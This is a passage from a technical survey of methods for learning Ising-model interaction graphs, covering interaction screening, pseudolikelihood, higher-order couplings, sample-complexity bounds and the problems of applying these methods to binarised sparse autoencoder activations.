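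Interaction screening as described so far uses whole samples. The same paper replaces the exponential with a polynomial and shows that averages of products of up to O(γ + log(1/α)) units are enough to recover the graph. This result is mainly of theoretical interest, because with 1,000 units, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, the theorem requires products of up to 16 units, of which there are about 4 × 10³⁴. The polynomial degree needed in the paper's experiments was several times smaller than the theorem requires.

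### How many samples are necessary?

Santhanam and Wainwright (2009), in *Information-theoretic limits of selecting binary graphical models in high dimensions*, proved limits that apply to every method, however slow. As Vuffray and colleagues quote the result, structure recovery requires at least

n ≥ max( e^(βd) ln(pd/4 − 1) / (4dα e^α), ln p / (2α tanh α) ).

With fewer samples, any method fails at least half the time on some model in the class, even if it is given the coupling values and only has to determine which units they connect. The first term reflects the difficulty of telling graphs apart when couplings are strong. The second reflects the difficulty of detecting weak couplings, and grows as 1/α² when α is small. The 2009 version of the paper states the bound with different constants and a slower-growing exponential, e^(γ/4).

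An example with three units shows why strong couplings are a problem. Suppose that two of the three possible pairs share a positive coupling, and we want to identify them. Samples in which all three units agree do not help, because they are equally likely under all three graphs. Only samples in which one unit differs from the other two are informative. These make up 22% of samples when the couplings are 1, 0.5% when they are 3, and about one in 11,000 when they are 5.

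For a worked example, take 1,000 units with at most four neighbours each, every coupling equal to 0.5, no fields and a failure probability of 5%. The factors in the structure theorem are then:

- max(d/16, 1/α²) = 4
- 2¹⁸ d(d + 1)² ≈ 2.6 × 10⁷
- e^(6βd) = e¹² ≈ 163,000
- ln(3p³/ε) ≈ 24.8

Their product is about 4 × 10¹⁴ samples. In the necessary condition, the strong-coupling term is about 4 and the weak-coupling term about 15, so the theorem requires nearly 30 trillion times the necessary minimum. Santhanam and Wainwright also prove that an exhaustive search over graphs succeeds with enough samples, about 55 billion here by their formula. Much of the gap therefore comes from the difficulty of proving tight bounds, not from interaction screening itself.

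In simulations, RISE needed far fewer samples than the theorem requires. Vuffray and colleagues ran it on square lattices of 9 to 64 units, with four neighbours per unit and couplings of 0.7. The smallest n at which all 45 trials recovered the exact graph was about 1.1 × 10⁵ ln p, while the theorem gives 3.2 × 10¹⁵ ln p for the same models. In a second experiment, on 16 units, the required n grew as e^(12.8β) when all couplings were positive and as e^(5.6β) when their signs were random, compared with e^(24β) in the theorem. Extrapolating these measurements to a lattice of 1,000 units with couplings of 0.5 gives roughly 60,000 samples. Even this may be too many, because the simulations used the theorem's penalty, which is about ten times the one Lokhov and colleagues later recommended for RISE.

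The theorem is useful for seeing how the required number of samples scales, but not for estimating how many are needed in practice. In the worked example, going from 1,000 units to 32,768 raises the requirement by only 42%, whereas doubling the degree to 8 raises it a million-fold. In the simulations, too, the number of units matters little and coupling strength matters a great deal, although the exponents are much smaller than the theorem's. Nguyen and colleagues' claim that interaction screening "nearly saturates" the information-theoretic bound for sparse models is also about scaling.

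### How the two methods differ

Pseudolikelihood can also be written as a reweighting. Each sample's contribution to its slope, sⱼ(sᵢ − tanh mᵢ), is equal to

sᵢsⱼ exp(−sᵢmᵢ) × sech mᵢ.

This is the interaction screening term multiplied by sech mᵢ, a factor that is small when the other units make unit i's state nearly certain. This factor limits the total weight of any sample to 2, whereas in interaction screening the weight can reach e^γ.

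With plenty of data and no penalty, the extra factor never makes the estimates of a single unit's parameters less accurate. The standard formula for the large-sample error of such estimators implies that interaction screening can at best match pseudolikelihood, as it does, for example, when the unit has only one neighbour. For a unit joined to three neighbours by couplings of 1, with no other couplings or fields, interaction screening needs about 50% more samples than pseudolikelihood to reach the same standard error.

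*Statistical mechanics of the inverse Ising problem and the optimal objective function* (Berg, 2016) found the same ordering in simulations of a dense model, with weak random couplings, typically about 0.05, between all pairs of 100 units. Without a penalty, interaction screening had a larger error than pseudolikelihood, and the optimisation failed for both below about three samples per unit. With a penalty on the squared couplings, their errors were nearly equal and within 2–3% of the best that any objective of this type could achieve.

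The two methods become identical as the couplings and fields approach zero. Lokhov and colleagues show that their objectives then agree up to second order, and that both methods' estimates depend only on the inverse of the correlation matrix. The choice therefore matters mainly when couplings are strong.

### The numerical comparison

Lokhov and colleagues compared RISE and thresholded pseudolikelihood with a new variant, logRISE, which minimises ln Sᵢ plus the penalty. The logarithm alone does not move the minimum, but once the penalty is added, logRISE gives the same estimate as RISE with penalty weight λSᵢ. At the true parameters, Sᵢ is the average of sech mᵢ, which is about 0.1 for a unit whose net influence is always 3 or −3, so the logarithm reduces the penalty for strongly coupled units. This may explain some of the differences below, but Lokhov and colleagues leave the reasons open.

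The main tests used 16 units without fields, few enough to sample exactly from all 65,536 joint states. Four models came from two graphs, a square lattice that wraps around at the edges and a random graph with three neighbours per unit, each with either all-positive couplings or couplings of random sign. A fifth model was the positive lattice with one weak negative coupling. In every model, one or two couplings stayed at a strength of 0.4 while the rest grew stronger. The required n was again the smallest at which all 45 trials succeeded, and at strong couplings it grew as e^(cγ). The table gives c for two of the models, along with the proven bound.

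| Method | Proven bound on c | Positive lattice with one weak negative coupling | Random graph, all couplings positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| logRISE | 10 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Thresholded pseudolikelihood | 8 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

The lattice with the negative coupling was the hardest model for all three methods. Its positive couplings make nearly all units agree in most samples, and the negative coupling largely cancels the correlation between the two units it joins, so that coupling is easy to miss. logRISE did best here, and its exponent of 3.8 is the only one of the three below 4, the exponent at which exhaustive search provably succeeds. At γ = 3, an exponent of 5.2 instead of 3.8 means 67 times as many samples, if the constants in front are equal.

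On the random graph with positive couplings, RISE did best and logRISE worst. On the four easier models, logRISE and pseudolikelihood scaled similarly overall. The proven bounds do not predict these results, since logRISE has the weakest bound but did best on the hardest model. All these exponents come from graphs of 16 units. Larger simulations of logRISE and pseudolikelihood, on lattices and random graphs with positive couplings, confirmed only that the required n grows with the logarithm of p.

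logRISE was also the least sensitive to the choice of penalty. In the formula for λ from the previous section, Lokhov and colleagues replace the factor 0.2 with 0.4 for RISE and 0.8 for logRISE. On random graphs with couplings of mixed sign, the range of good values was much narrower for RISE and pseudolikelihood than for logRISE.

Lokhov and colleagues also ran logRISE on the D-Wave data from the previous section. The chip's effective couplings ranged from roughly 0.2 to 1.9, and its biases changed slightly between the 50 batches of samples. logRISE made one error, a false edge between two distant units, while pseudolikelihood made two. A different threshold would have removed logRISE's error and given the exact wiring. The estimate based only on the inverse correlation matrix made very many errors. These results support using either full method over the inverse-correlation shortcut, but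 a difference of one edge on one chip is weak evidence about which of the two is better.

### Which method to choose

If the Ising model describes the data well and the couplings are strong, logRISE is the better choice. It did best on the hardest graph, works even with a poorly chosen penalty, and takes about as much computation as pseudolikelihood when run with a first-order solver.

For a table of activations, thresholded pseudolikelihood is the safer first choice. The Ising model may not fit such data, in which case samples that are nearly impossible under the model may be common. Interaction screening can give each of these samples a weight of up to e^γ, so a few odd inputs can dominate the fit. Pseudolikelihood also runs on any standard logistic regression software, and held-out samples provide a direct check of its predictions.

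The developers of interaction screening sometimes use pseudolikelihood. *Discrete distributions are learnable from metastable samples* (Jayakumar, Lokhov and colleagues, 2026) studies data from a simulation that is stuck in one region of its state space. In one test with 5,000 units, the simulation stayed in a region that has almost no probability under the true distribution. Pseudolikelihood still recovered the coupling and the field accurately, while maximum likelihood gave the field the wrong sign. Pseudolikelihood succeeds because the probability of one unit given the others is almost the same inside the region as in the full distribution. The paper notes that the same argument applies to interaction screening, so this robustness is not a reason to prefer either method.

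If pseudolikelihood finds strong, mostly positive couplings, running logRISE on the same table is worthwhile because the two methods differed most in this regime. Edges that appear in only one of the two graphs need checking on fresh samples. Agreement between the graphs is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both methods assume the same pairwise model and would miss a triple coupling.

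## Couplings among three or more units

With pairwise terms only, pseudolikelihood and interaction screening both miss the triple coupling of K = 0.5 in the parity example. When all parameters are zero, the slope of either objective with respect to the coupling between units 1 and 2 equals the average of s₁s₂, up to sign. That average is zero, and so are the slopes with respect to the fields. Setting all the parameters to zero is therefore the best fit, and more data does not change this.

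Adding the product s₂s₃ to the regression for unit 1, with coefficient K̂, is enough to find the coupling. The slope for K̂ is the average of s₂s₃(s₁ − tanh(K̂s₂s₃)), which equals tanh 0.5 − tanh K̂ and is zero only at K̂ = 0.5. The fitted model then predicts that s₁ equals s₂s₃ with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. Interaction screening gives the same coefficient, because its objective becomes 0.73e^(−K̂) + 0.27e^(K̂), which is smallest at K̂ = 0.5. Both methods therefore work at higher orders once the predictors include the right products, but it is hard to know which products to add.

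### Which triple couplings leave a pairwise trace

Many triple couplings are easier to notice than parity. Suppose a weight w raises the log-probability only when units 1, 2 and 3 are all active. With xᵢ = (1 + sᵢ)/2, which is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, this term is

w x₁x₂x₃ = (w/8)(1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₂s₃).

A single weight w on the product of three 0/1 units becomes three fields, three pairwise couplings and one triple coupling in +1/−1 coding, each equal to w/8. If w = 2 and there are no other terms, each is 0.25. In a pseudolikelihood fit limited to pairwise terms, each pairwise coupling is about 0.29. The fitted model is wrong because it omits the triple coupling, but it does connect the three units.

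A weight w that acts only when k units are all active becomes a coupling of w/2ᵏ at every order, so the couplings get weaker as k grows. With five units and w = 2, each coupling is only about 0.06.

The coding also affects what a penalised fit finds. Both codings can represent the same distributions if the fit includes every lower-order product, but an ℓ1 penalty favours descriptions with few, small coefficients. The all-active coupling needs one coefficient in 0/1 coding and seven in +1/−1 coding. These counts are reversed for a parity coupling K, and its seven coefficients in 0/1 coding have absolute values that add up to 26K. Neither coding is better for every kind of coupling, though 0/1 coding has a further drawback for rarely active units because their product is almost always zero.

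A parity coupling is invisible to a pairwise fit only when the units are balanced. If each unit in the example has a field of −1, it is active in about 19% of samples, and every pair has a correlation of about −0.16. Unit 3 is then usually inactive (s₃ = −1), so the term K s₁s₂s₃ mostly acts like a pairwise coupling of −K between units 1 and 2. The hardest higher-order couplings to find are those whose effects on smaller groups cancel. This happens automatically for a pure parity coupling in balanced units, but in rarely active units other couplings would have to offset its pairwise effects.

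### The generalised objective

Vuffray, Misra and Lokhov (2019), in *Efficient Learning of Discrete Graphical Models*, extend interaction screening to couplings of any order. Their Generalized Regularized Interaction Screening Estimator (GRISE) minimises, for each unit i,

Sᵢ = average of exp(−Σ θ_A s_A).

The sum runs over all candidate sets A that contain unit i, s_A is the product of the states in A, and θ_A is the coupling for that set. Instead of using a penalty, GRISE requires the absolute values of the θ_A to sum to at most γ̂, an upper bound on the width that the user supplies. Every product that contains sᵢ changes sign when unit i flips, so the cancellation from the previous section still works.

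What could go wrong is that several terms together imitate another term. The local learnability condition rules this out for a chosen group of target sets. Let x_A be the difference between two allowed values of θ_A. The condition requires a constant ρ > 0 such that

average of (Σ x_A s_A)² ≥ ρ x_B²

for every target set B. A change in the coupling for B must therefore have a noticeable effect on the net influence on unit i, whatever happens to the other couplings at the same time.

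The condition can fail even for two units. Suppose their log-probability is written as θ₁s₁(s₂ − 1) + θ₂s₂(s₁ − 1) + θ₃(s₁ + s₂), plus a constant. The joint distribution determines all three parameters, but the conditional probability of unit 1 depends only on θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₃ − θ₁. Raising θ₁ and θ₃ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount leaves this conditional probability unchanged, so no fit to unit 1 alone can recover the parameters. Using plain products of +1/−1 states as the terms avoids this problem.

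For such products, Vuffray and colleagues prove the condition for maximal sets, which are candidates that no larger candidate contains. If B is a maximal set of L units that includes unit i, and everything outside B is fixed, then each of the other L − 1 members takes either state with probability at least ½e^(−2γ). Each of their joint states therefore has probability at least (½e^(−2γ))^(L−1). Every other candidate leaves out at least one of these members. Flipping that member changes the sign of s_B but not of the other candidate's product, so the other terms cannot reproduce s_B across all the joint states.

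The resulting ρ is at least (½e^(−2γ))^(L−1). This bound does not depend on the number of units, but it can be very small. For a triple with γ = 3, it is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

The argument fails for a pair that lies inside larger candidate groups. In a table of 32,768 features, units 1 and 2 belong to 32,766 candidate triples. If each triple's estimate is off by only 0.0001, the errors add up to about 3.3 in samples where all the other units are inactive, and in those samples they look exactly like a strong pairwise coupling between units 1 and 2.

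### Removing candidates from the largest order down

The same paper builds a complete algorithm, SUPRISE, around this property of maximal sets. It starts with every set of up to L units as a candidate and repeats three steps:

1. Run GRISE for each unit, with all remaining candidates in the objective.
2. For each maximal candidate, average the estimates from the fits for its members.
3. Remove the maximal candidates whose average is below α/2 in absolute value.

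After the first round, some sets of L − 1 units no longer lie inside any candidate, so they become maximal and the next round tests them. The algorithm stops after L rounds.

Suppose units 1, 2 and 3 have a parity coupling, units 3 and 4 have a pairwise coupling, and L = 3. The first round tests all four triples and keeps only {1, 2, 3}. The second round tests the pairs {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}, and keeps {3, 4}. It skips the pairs inside {1, 2, 3} because that triple is still a candidate. Every unit belongs to a surviving set, so the third round has nothing to remove.

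The output is the list of maximal interacting sets, which is also the structure that the theorem covers. The theorem also bounds the error in the couplings of these sets, but not in the couplings of smaller sets inside them. Here α is the smallest absolute coupling among the maximal sets only.

An analyst therefore cannot use the guarantee to distinguish the parity coupling from the all-active coupling. Both have {1, 2, 3} as their only maximal set, and they differ in the fields and pairwise couplings inside the triple, which the theorem does not cover. This does not affect the interaction graph, since a triple coupling joins all three pairs anyway. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst can refit the model using only the surviving sets and their subsets. Few terms then remain, so tiny errors no longer accumulate over thousands of triples.

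### Sample bounds at higher order

For binary units, SUPRISE recovers the structure with probability at least 1 − ε if

n ≥ 2¹² 4ᴸ γ̂²(1 + γ̂)² e^(4γL) α⁻⁴ log(4Lp^(2L−1)/ε).

Leaving out constants and the factors in γ̂, this is of order α⁻⁴ 4ᴸ e^(4γL) L log p. The dependence on the user's bound γ̂ is only polynomial, so a loose guess increases this quantity far less than a large width γ does. With γ and α fixed, raising the order L by one multiplies the main factors by 4e^(4γ), which is about 218 for γ = 1 and 650,000 for γ = 3. The running time is about pᴸ, up to logarithmic factors.

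The Sparsitron, described in the section on pseudolikelihood, has a bound of the same form. Klivans and Meka extend it to order t by giving each regression all products of up to t − 1 other units as predictors. The extended algorithm recovers the interaction graph from e^(O(t)) e^(O(γt)) log(p)/α⁴ samples, in time proportional to npᵗ. The SUPRISE bound has explicit constants, so it can be used to estimate the required number of samples. The Sparsitron is simpler, since it needs only one online pass over the data and a final check.

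That final check deals with the same accumulation of small errors. For each candidate set, the algorithm adds up the fitted terms that contain the set, evaluates the total on fresh samples and takes the median. For a maximal set, this median is close to the true coupling even when the fitted coefficient is not. Klivans and Meka's method can also recover the coefficients of every order, accurately enough to approximate the probability of every joint state. The bound for this grows as p⁴ᵗ, which is about 10⁵⁴ for triples among 32,768 features.

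Even the structure bound is very pessimistic in easy cases. Suppose a table of 32,768 units contains the parity triple with K = 0.5, and all the other units are independent and balanced. With α, γ and γ̂ all equal to 0.5 and a failure probability of 5%, the sample bound in the SUPRISE theorem is 55 billion. A direct search that computes the average product for every triple and keeps those above 0.37 needs only about 500 samples to pick out the true triple alone with a probability of over 95%. This search works only because nothing else in the table creates triple correlations.

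It is unclear how much of the gap better proofs could close. Vuffray and colleagues note that the minimum number of samples needed for general models of this kind is unknown. They suspect that the α⁻⁴ comes from replacing the penalty with a limit, because the penalised version for pairwise models achieves α⁻². They leave open whether a penalty would also achieve α⁻² at higher orders.

### The number of candidates

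The direct search also shows that computation may be a bigger obstacle than data. In both bounds, the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the computation grows with the number itself. The table shows the number of candidates for 32,768 features.

| Order | Candidate sets | Memory at 4 bytes per set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4 × 10⁸ | 2.1 GB |
| 3 | 5.9 × 10¹² | 23 TB |
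| 4 | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 190 PB |

A third-order fit has about 5.4 × 10⁸ parameters per unit, and computing all the slopes once takes about 16,000 times as long as in the pairwise case. If the pairwise computation takes ten seconds, the third-order one takes about two days, and an optimiser must repeat it many times. Smaller tables are manageable, since 1,000 units form 1.7 × 10⁸ triples, fewer than the number of pairs in the full dictionary.

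### Why a faster general algorithm is unlikely

Learning sparse parities with noise, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, suggests that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general. Each example consists of p random bits and a label. The label is the product of k of the bits, except that noise flips it in a fixed fraction of examples. The task is to find the k bits.

Klivans and Meka use a construction by Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah to turn the parity problem into a coupling problem. They treat the label as one more unit, y, and use the distribution proportional to exp(K y s_A), where A is the hidden set of k bits. The bits are independent and balanced, and y equals s_A with a fixed probability above one half. With K = 0.5 this probability is 0.73, so the noise rate is 27%. Samples from this distribution are exactly the examples in the parity problem, so an algorithm that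 finds the coupling of order k + 1 also finds the hidden bits.

The problem is hard because partial guesses give no signal. Any k of the k + 1 coupled units are independent, so a set with one wrong member looks the same as a set with no correct members. A search therefore cannot start from a promising pair and add units one at a time.

About k log(p/k) examples contain enough information to identify the set, but the best known algorithms take time p^(ck), with c between ½ and 1, according to *Bypassing the Noisy Parity Barrier* (Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel, 2024). An algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than k would be a major breakthrough. The lack of one is strong evidence, but not proof, that p^(O(L)) time is necessary in the worst case. This evidence does not apply to couplings that leave a pairwise trace, such as the all-active kind, for which faster methods may exist.

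### Learning from dynamics

The parity argument assumes independent samples, so it does not apply to the setting of Gaitonde and colleagues, who observe a system as it changes. They study Glauber dynamics, which repeatedly picks a unit at random and redraws its state from its conditional distribution given all the others. If every unit has a bounded number of neighbours, about p log p updates are enough to recover the interaction graph, in about p² log p time. The order of the couplings affects only the constant factor, which grows with dᴸ and e^(γL).

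Their algorithm tests one pair of units at a time. To decide whether i and j are neighbours, it looks for short stretches in which unit i updates twice, then unit j updates, then unit i updates twice more. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be 1 if unit i is active after its first and second updates and 0 otherwise, and let Y₁′ and Y₂′ be the same for its last two. The algorithm averages

Z = Y₁Y₂ − 2Y₁Y₁′ + Y₁′Y₂′

over all such stretches. If no other neighbour of i or j updates in between, the average of Z is the average of (q − q′)², where q and q′ are the probabilities that unit i is active when it updates before and after unit j does. It is zero if the two units are not neighbours.

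In the parity example, flipping unit 2 changes the probability that unit 1 is active from 0.73 to 0.27 or the reverse, depending on unit 3. The two changes cancel in an ordinary average, but the square of each is 0.21. Unit 2 flips in about 39% of its updates, so Z averages about 0.08.

Independent samples do not allow this comparison, because in a large table two samples almost never differ in only one unit. The comparison also requires repeated updates of unit i. The paper proves that, in an idealised version of the problem, observing unit i once for each state of unit j is not always enough to determine whether they are neighbours, even with infinitely many repetitions.

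In experiments on parity problems of moderate size, the algorithm also recovered the graph in reasonable time. The Sparsitron, given independent samples, could not recover it even approximately. Using dynamics also lets the method find the correct graph among the observed units when other units are hidden.

The main drawback is that the observer must see every update, including those in which the unit keeps its state. *Better Models and Algorithms for Learning Ising Models from Dynamics* (Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs only the changes of state, but only for pairwise models. Two papers from 2026, *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models from a Glauber Trajectory Without Mixing* and *Mixing-Free and Signal-Optimal Learning of Gaussian Graphical Models from Glauber Dynamics*, study Gaussian models, which are also pairwise.

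None of these results applies directly to activation samples, because a sparse autoencoder computes all its features at once and many features change together from one token to the next. The 2024 result suggests that it could help to have groups of inputs that differ in one feature and agree on nearly all the others. It is an open question whether edited text could provide such groups, and the proofs would not cover edited text.

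### Replacing the list of products with a neural network

For an ordinary table of samples, a neural network can replace the explicit list of products. Abhijith J., Lokhov and colleagues (2020) call their version NeurISE in *Learning of Discrete Graphical Models with Neural Networks*. For each unit i, a small network takes the states of all the other units and returns a number, N, as an estimate of the net influence. Training minimises the average of exp(−sᵢN). With unlimited data and a large enough network, the N that minimises this average is the true net influence, whatever the order of the couplings.

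This works well when the couplings follow a simple pattern. In one test, ten units in a row had couplings among groups of up to six neighbouring units, and all groups of the same size had the same coupling strength. GRISE with products up to order five had 256 parameters per unit and failed regardless of the number of samples. A neural network with 221 parameters had a lower error, which continued to fall with more data. GRISE with all 382 parameters up to order six did best, as expected, since it could represent the true model exactly.

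With 15 units, sixth-order GRISE needed more than 3,400 parameters per unit, which was too many for the hardware. A neural network with 349 parameters learned the distribution well and beat fourth-order GRISE, which had 469. The neural network loses this advantage on pairwise models, because pairwise GRISE already has the right form and needs fewer parameters.

To identify each unit's neighbours, which the trained network does not show directly, Abhijith J. and colleagues start the weights on the inputs at zero and add an ℓ1 penalty on those weights alone. The weights for non-neighbours then stay close to zero, and a histogram shows a gap between them and the rest. In a test on 15 units with a chain of pairwise couplings and one fifth-order coupling, this method recovered every neighbourhood from a million samples. In the recovered graph, the fifth-order coupling appeared as five units all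 joined to one another. Ten pairwise couplings could have produced the same graph, so identifying the order takes a further step.

NeurISE has no proof of recovery. Its objective is not convex in the network's weights, so training can stop at a poor solution, and the paper leaves open whether any guarantee on the structure is possible. The paper argues that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent will keep training out of bad local minima, but the parity problem is a reason to doubt this for large tables, because the hardness argument applies to every algorithm that uses independent samples, including one that trains a network. The structure tests used at most 30 units, which have only 4,060 triples and 27,405 groups of four, so an exhaustive search would also have been feasible.

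For 32,768 features, a network with ten units in its first layer would have about 330,000 parameters per feature, roughly 1,600 times fewer than third-order GRISE. That makes the fit computationally feasible, but we can't tell from the parameter count whether training would find a balanced parity coupling.

### Preselecting candidates

It takes less computation to find each unit's likely neighbours first and then consider only products within that neighbourhood. Abhijith J. and colleagues propose using NeurISE for the first step and GRISE for the second, which reduces the number of parameters per unit from order pᴸ to order Dᴸ, where D is the size of the neighbourhood. With 50 likely neighbours per feature, each third-order fit has 1,225 triples. The whole dictionary then has about 40 million triple terms, which is fewer than the number of pairs.

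A pairwise fit can also provide the neighbourhoods. This would be enough to find the all-active coupling with w = 2, whose three pairs each have a fitted coupling of about 0.29. But it would miss the balanced parity coupling, because none of the three units would be in another's neighbourhood.

The objective in the second step is still convex, but its guarantee now depends on the first step, because the theorem assumes that the candidates include every set that truly interacts. If the preselection drops one, the remaining terms partly absorb its effect, and GRISE can return couplings that do not exist. Similarly, when the table is restricted to a few hundred chosen features, an omitted feature becomes a hidden cause and can create higher-order couplings among those that remain.

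For a full dictionary, it is sensible to preselect with a generous threshold, so that weak pairwise traces survive, and to estimate the triple couplings on samples not used for selection. A triple that passes is evidence of a higher-order coupling, provided that the candidate list is close to complete. Finding none is weaker evidence that such couplings are absent, because the search covers only those that leave a trace among pairs. An exhaustive third-order fit on about 1,000 features can check for couplings that leave no such trace within that subset.

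## Turning activations into binary, independent samples

The guarantees in the last three sections assume that rows are independent, that every entry is +1 or −1, and that every joint state can occur. A trained network's activations are real numbers, often with a limit on how many can be non-zero at once, and consecutive rows usually come from the same text. Each of these departures from the assumptions has a different effect on the estimated couplings.

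### Cutting continuous values

An SAE feature has a natural cutoff at zero, because a feature at zero is inactive and adds nothing to the reconstruction. Neurons with smooth activation functions have no such inactive state. GELU, a common example of these functions, turns negative inputs into small negative outputs, down to about −0.17. A cutoff at zero would put outputs of 0.01 and −0.01 in opposite classes, although they have nearly the same effect on the rest of the network.

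Cutting activations into binary values can create a coupling between neurons that are conditionally independent. Suppose three neurons have Gaussian values and form a chain, so that neurons 1 and 3 are independent given the value of neuron 2. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.8, neurons 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.8² = 0.64. Cutting each neuron at its mean turns a Gaussian correlation of r into a binary correlation of (2/π) arcsin r, which is 0.59 for neighbours and 0.44 for the two ends. In a true binary chain, the ends would have a correlation of 0.59² ≈ 0.35. The binary table therefore has a coupling of about 0.20 between neurons 1 and 3, compared with 0.58 between neighbours. This coupling appears because the binary value of neuron 2 shows whether it is above its mean but not by how much, and neuron 1 carries some of the missing information.

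The same cut can hide a real dependence. If a direct negative dependence between neurons 1 and 3 lowers their correlation from 0.64 to 0.52, their correlation given neuron 2 is −0.33, but the coupling between units 1 and 3 after the cut is exactly zero. The cut removes dependence on size alone even more easily. If one neuron is large whenever another is far from zero in either direction, a cut at zero can make the two units independent.

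The choice of threshold also affects higher-order couplings. For example, three jointly Gaussian neurons with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair have no dependence beyond pairs. Thresholding them at the mean gives no triple coupling, but thresholding one standard deviation above the mean makes each unit active in 16% of samples and gives a triple coupling of about −0.055, alongside pairwise couplings of 0.31. A weak triple coupling among thresholded neurons may therefore come from the threshold. Refitting with a few different thresholds is an easy way to check.

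These effects persist with more data because the couplings correctly describe the binary table, not the neurons behind it. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, describe the problem for chains and for forks, where one variable influences two others. They treat each discrete variable as a binned Gaussian variable, find the correlations that best reproduce the observed share of samples in each combination of bins, and use those correlations to test for conditional independence. An earlier version, *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2024), first reduced every variable to two levels, which wastes information when variables have more than two.

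These tests are for people who have only binned data, such as answers on a five-point scale. Someone studying a network has the original values and can model them directly.

### Interaction screening without a cut

Shah, Shah and Wornell (2020), in *On Learning Continuous Pairwise Markov Random Fields*, extend interaction screening to continuous variables. Their model for values x₁, …, xₚ is

log density = constant + Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

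where each gᵢⱼ is a weighted sum of chosen functions, such as products of powers of xᵢ and xⱼ or sines and cosines. The cancellation from the binary case still works if every function of xᵢ in the objective averages to zero over the range of xᵢ, as sᵢ does over its two values. Subtracting a constant from each function is enough to ensure this. At the true parameters, the weights then make unit i uniform over its range and independent of all the others.

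The number of samples the method needs to recover the graph grows with log p and exponentially with the degree, and the running time is about p². Earlier methods for continuous data needed incoherence or similar conditions that are hard to verify. Shah and colleagues mainly require the variables, functions and weights to be bounded.

The requirement that activations lie in a bounded interval is easy to meet formally, but the guarantee also depends on the interval's size. If two neurons range from −10 to 10, a coefficient of only 0.1 on their product can change the log-density by 10. This affects the guarantee as much as a very strong coupling would in the binary model. Rescaling the neurons to a smaller range doesn't help, because the coefficient increases to compensate.

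For neurons with smooth activations and moderate ranges, this is a better starting point than an arbitrary cutoff. It does not suit SAE features, which are exactly zero on most inputs, because a density on an interval gives any single value zero probability. A suitable model would need one part for whether a feature is active and another for how strongly it activates, and the theorem does not cover such a mixture. Binary units therefore remain the practical choice for features.

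### Codes with a fixed number of active features

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature values for each input and sets the rest to zero. When exactly k of the p features are active, any p − 1 of them determine the last one. It is active if k − 1 of the others are active, and inactive if k are. Most joint states never occur, so positivity fails.

One way to see the effect on the couplings comes from optimisation, where people often replace a hard constraint with a penalty. Kužel, Koniorczyk and Povh (2026), in *Linear and Quadratic Penalties for Cardinality Constraints in Unconstrained Binary Optimization*, study the penalty η(Σxᵢ − k)², where xᵢ = (1 + sᵢ)/2 is the 0/1 coding of unit i. Subtracting it from the log-probability gives

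−η(Σxᵢ − k)² = constant − (η/2) Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢsⱼ − (η/2)(p − 2k) Σᵢ sᵢ.

Every pair of units gets a coupling of −η/2, so the graph is complete and each unit has degree p − 1. The exact constraint corresponds to infinite η, which makes the width infinite and every sample bound in the earlier sections useless. Even η = 1 gives a width of about 32,700 for 32,768 features with k = 64.

Without a penalty on the couplings, both estimators diverge. Equal negative couplings and a matching field predict unit i's state perfectly, and scaling up both the couplings and the field always improves the fit. The pseudolikelihood term rises towards its maximum of zero and the interaction screening objective falls towards its minimum of zero, but neither reaches zero at finite parameters.

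The couplings are also ambiguous. Since the sum of all the states is fixed at S = 2k − p, adding cᵢ + cⱼ to every coupling Jᵢⱼ and subtracting S cᵢ from every field hᵢ leaves the distribution unchanged for any numbers cᵢ. For example, features that are independent apart from the constraint have the same distribution as features with a coupling of 0.2 between every pair. An analyst can still choose the version with the most zeros, but the data don't determine that choice.

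Leonardi and Severino (2023), in *Model selection for Markov random fields on graphs under a mixing condition*, note that the graph is well defined under a weaker condition than positivity. The condition is that if conditioning on either of two sets of units makes unit i independent of all the others, then conditioning on their intersection does too. A TopK code in which every choice of k features can occur meets this condition, because the only set that makes unit i independent of the rest is the full set of other units. The correct graph is therefore complete, so it gives no information about the features. *Learning Hard-Constrained Models with One Sample* (2023) gives a condition for estimating parameters when some states are impossible, but for problems in which the graph is already known.

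### How much the constraint matters in practice

For a large dictionary, the constraint has almost no effect on a penalised fit. Suppose all 32,768 features are equally common and independent apart from the requirement that exactly 64 are active. The correlation between any two is then −1/(p − 1), or about −0.00003. With all couplings at zero, the slope of the pseudolikelihood with respect to each coupling is about −2.4 × 10⁻⁷. This is much smaller in magnitude than the ℓ1 penalty from the pseudolikelihood section, where λ ≈ 0.001 for a million samples, so every coupling stays at zero. By the same formula for λ, the constraint would start to produce false edges only above about 10¹³ samples.

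Real features differ in frequency and are not independent. When an input would activate more than k features, TopK keeps only the k strongest, which can produce negative couplings between features that would otherwise appear together. How much this happens may depend on the position in the text.

Leaving features out of the table also loosens the constraint. In the same example, a table of 1,000 randomly chosen features has about two active per row, and the number active outside it, about 62, can vary. The constraint then gives each pair in the table a coupling of roughly −1/(4r), where r is the average number of active features left out, or about −0.004 here. These weak couplings still add about 4 to the width of each unit, but their combined effect is much smaller because nearly all the features are inactive at any one time. However, the omitted features become hidden causes.

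Psychologists face a related problem when they study only patients with at least a certain number of symptoms. Boot, de Ron and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score*, explain that this selection weakens positive couplings between symptoms and can turn weak ones negative. To correct for this in pseudolikelihood, they regress each symptom on the others after dropping every patient whose other symptoms number exactly one fewer than the cutoff, since such a patient must have the remaining symptom to be in the sample. On simulated data from a network of nine symptoms with 29 positive couplings, the correction recovered the network of the unselected population.

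The same correction works for an SAE that allows at most k active features. For each feature, the analyst drops the rows in which k other features are active. But if exactly k features are always active, the other features determine whether this one is active in every row, so the correction would drop every row.

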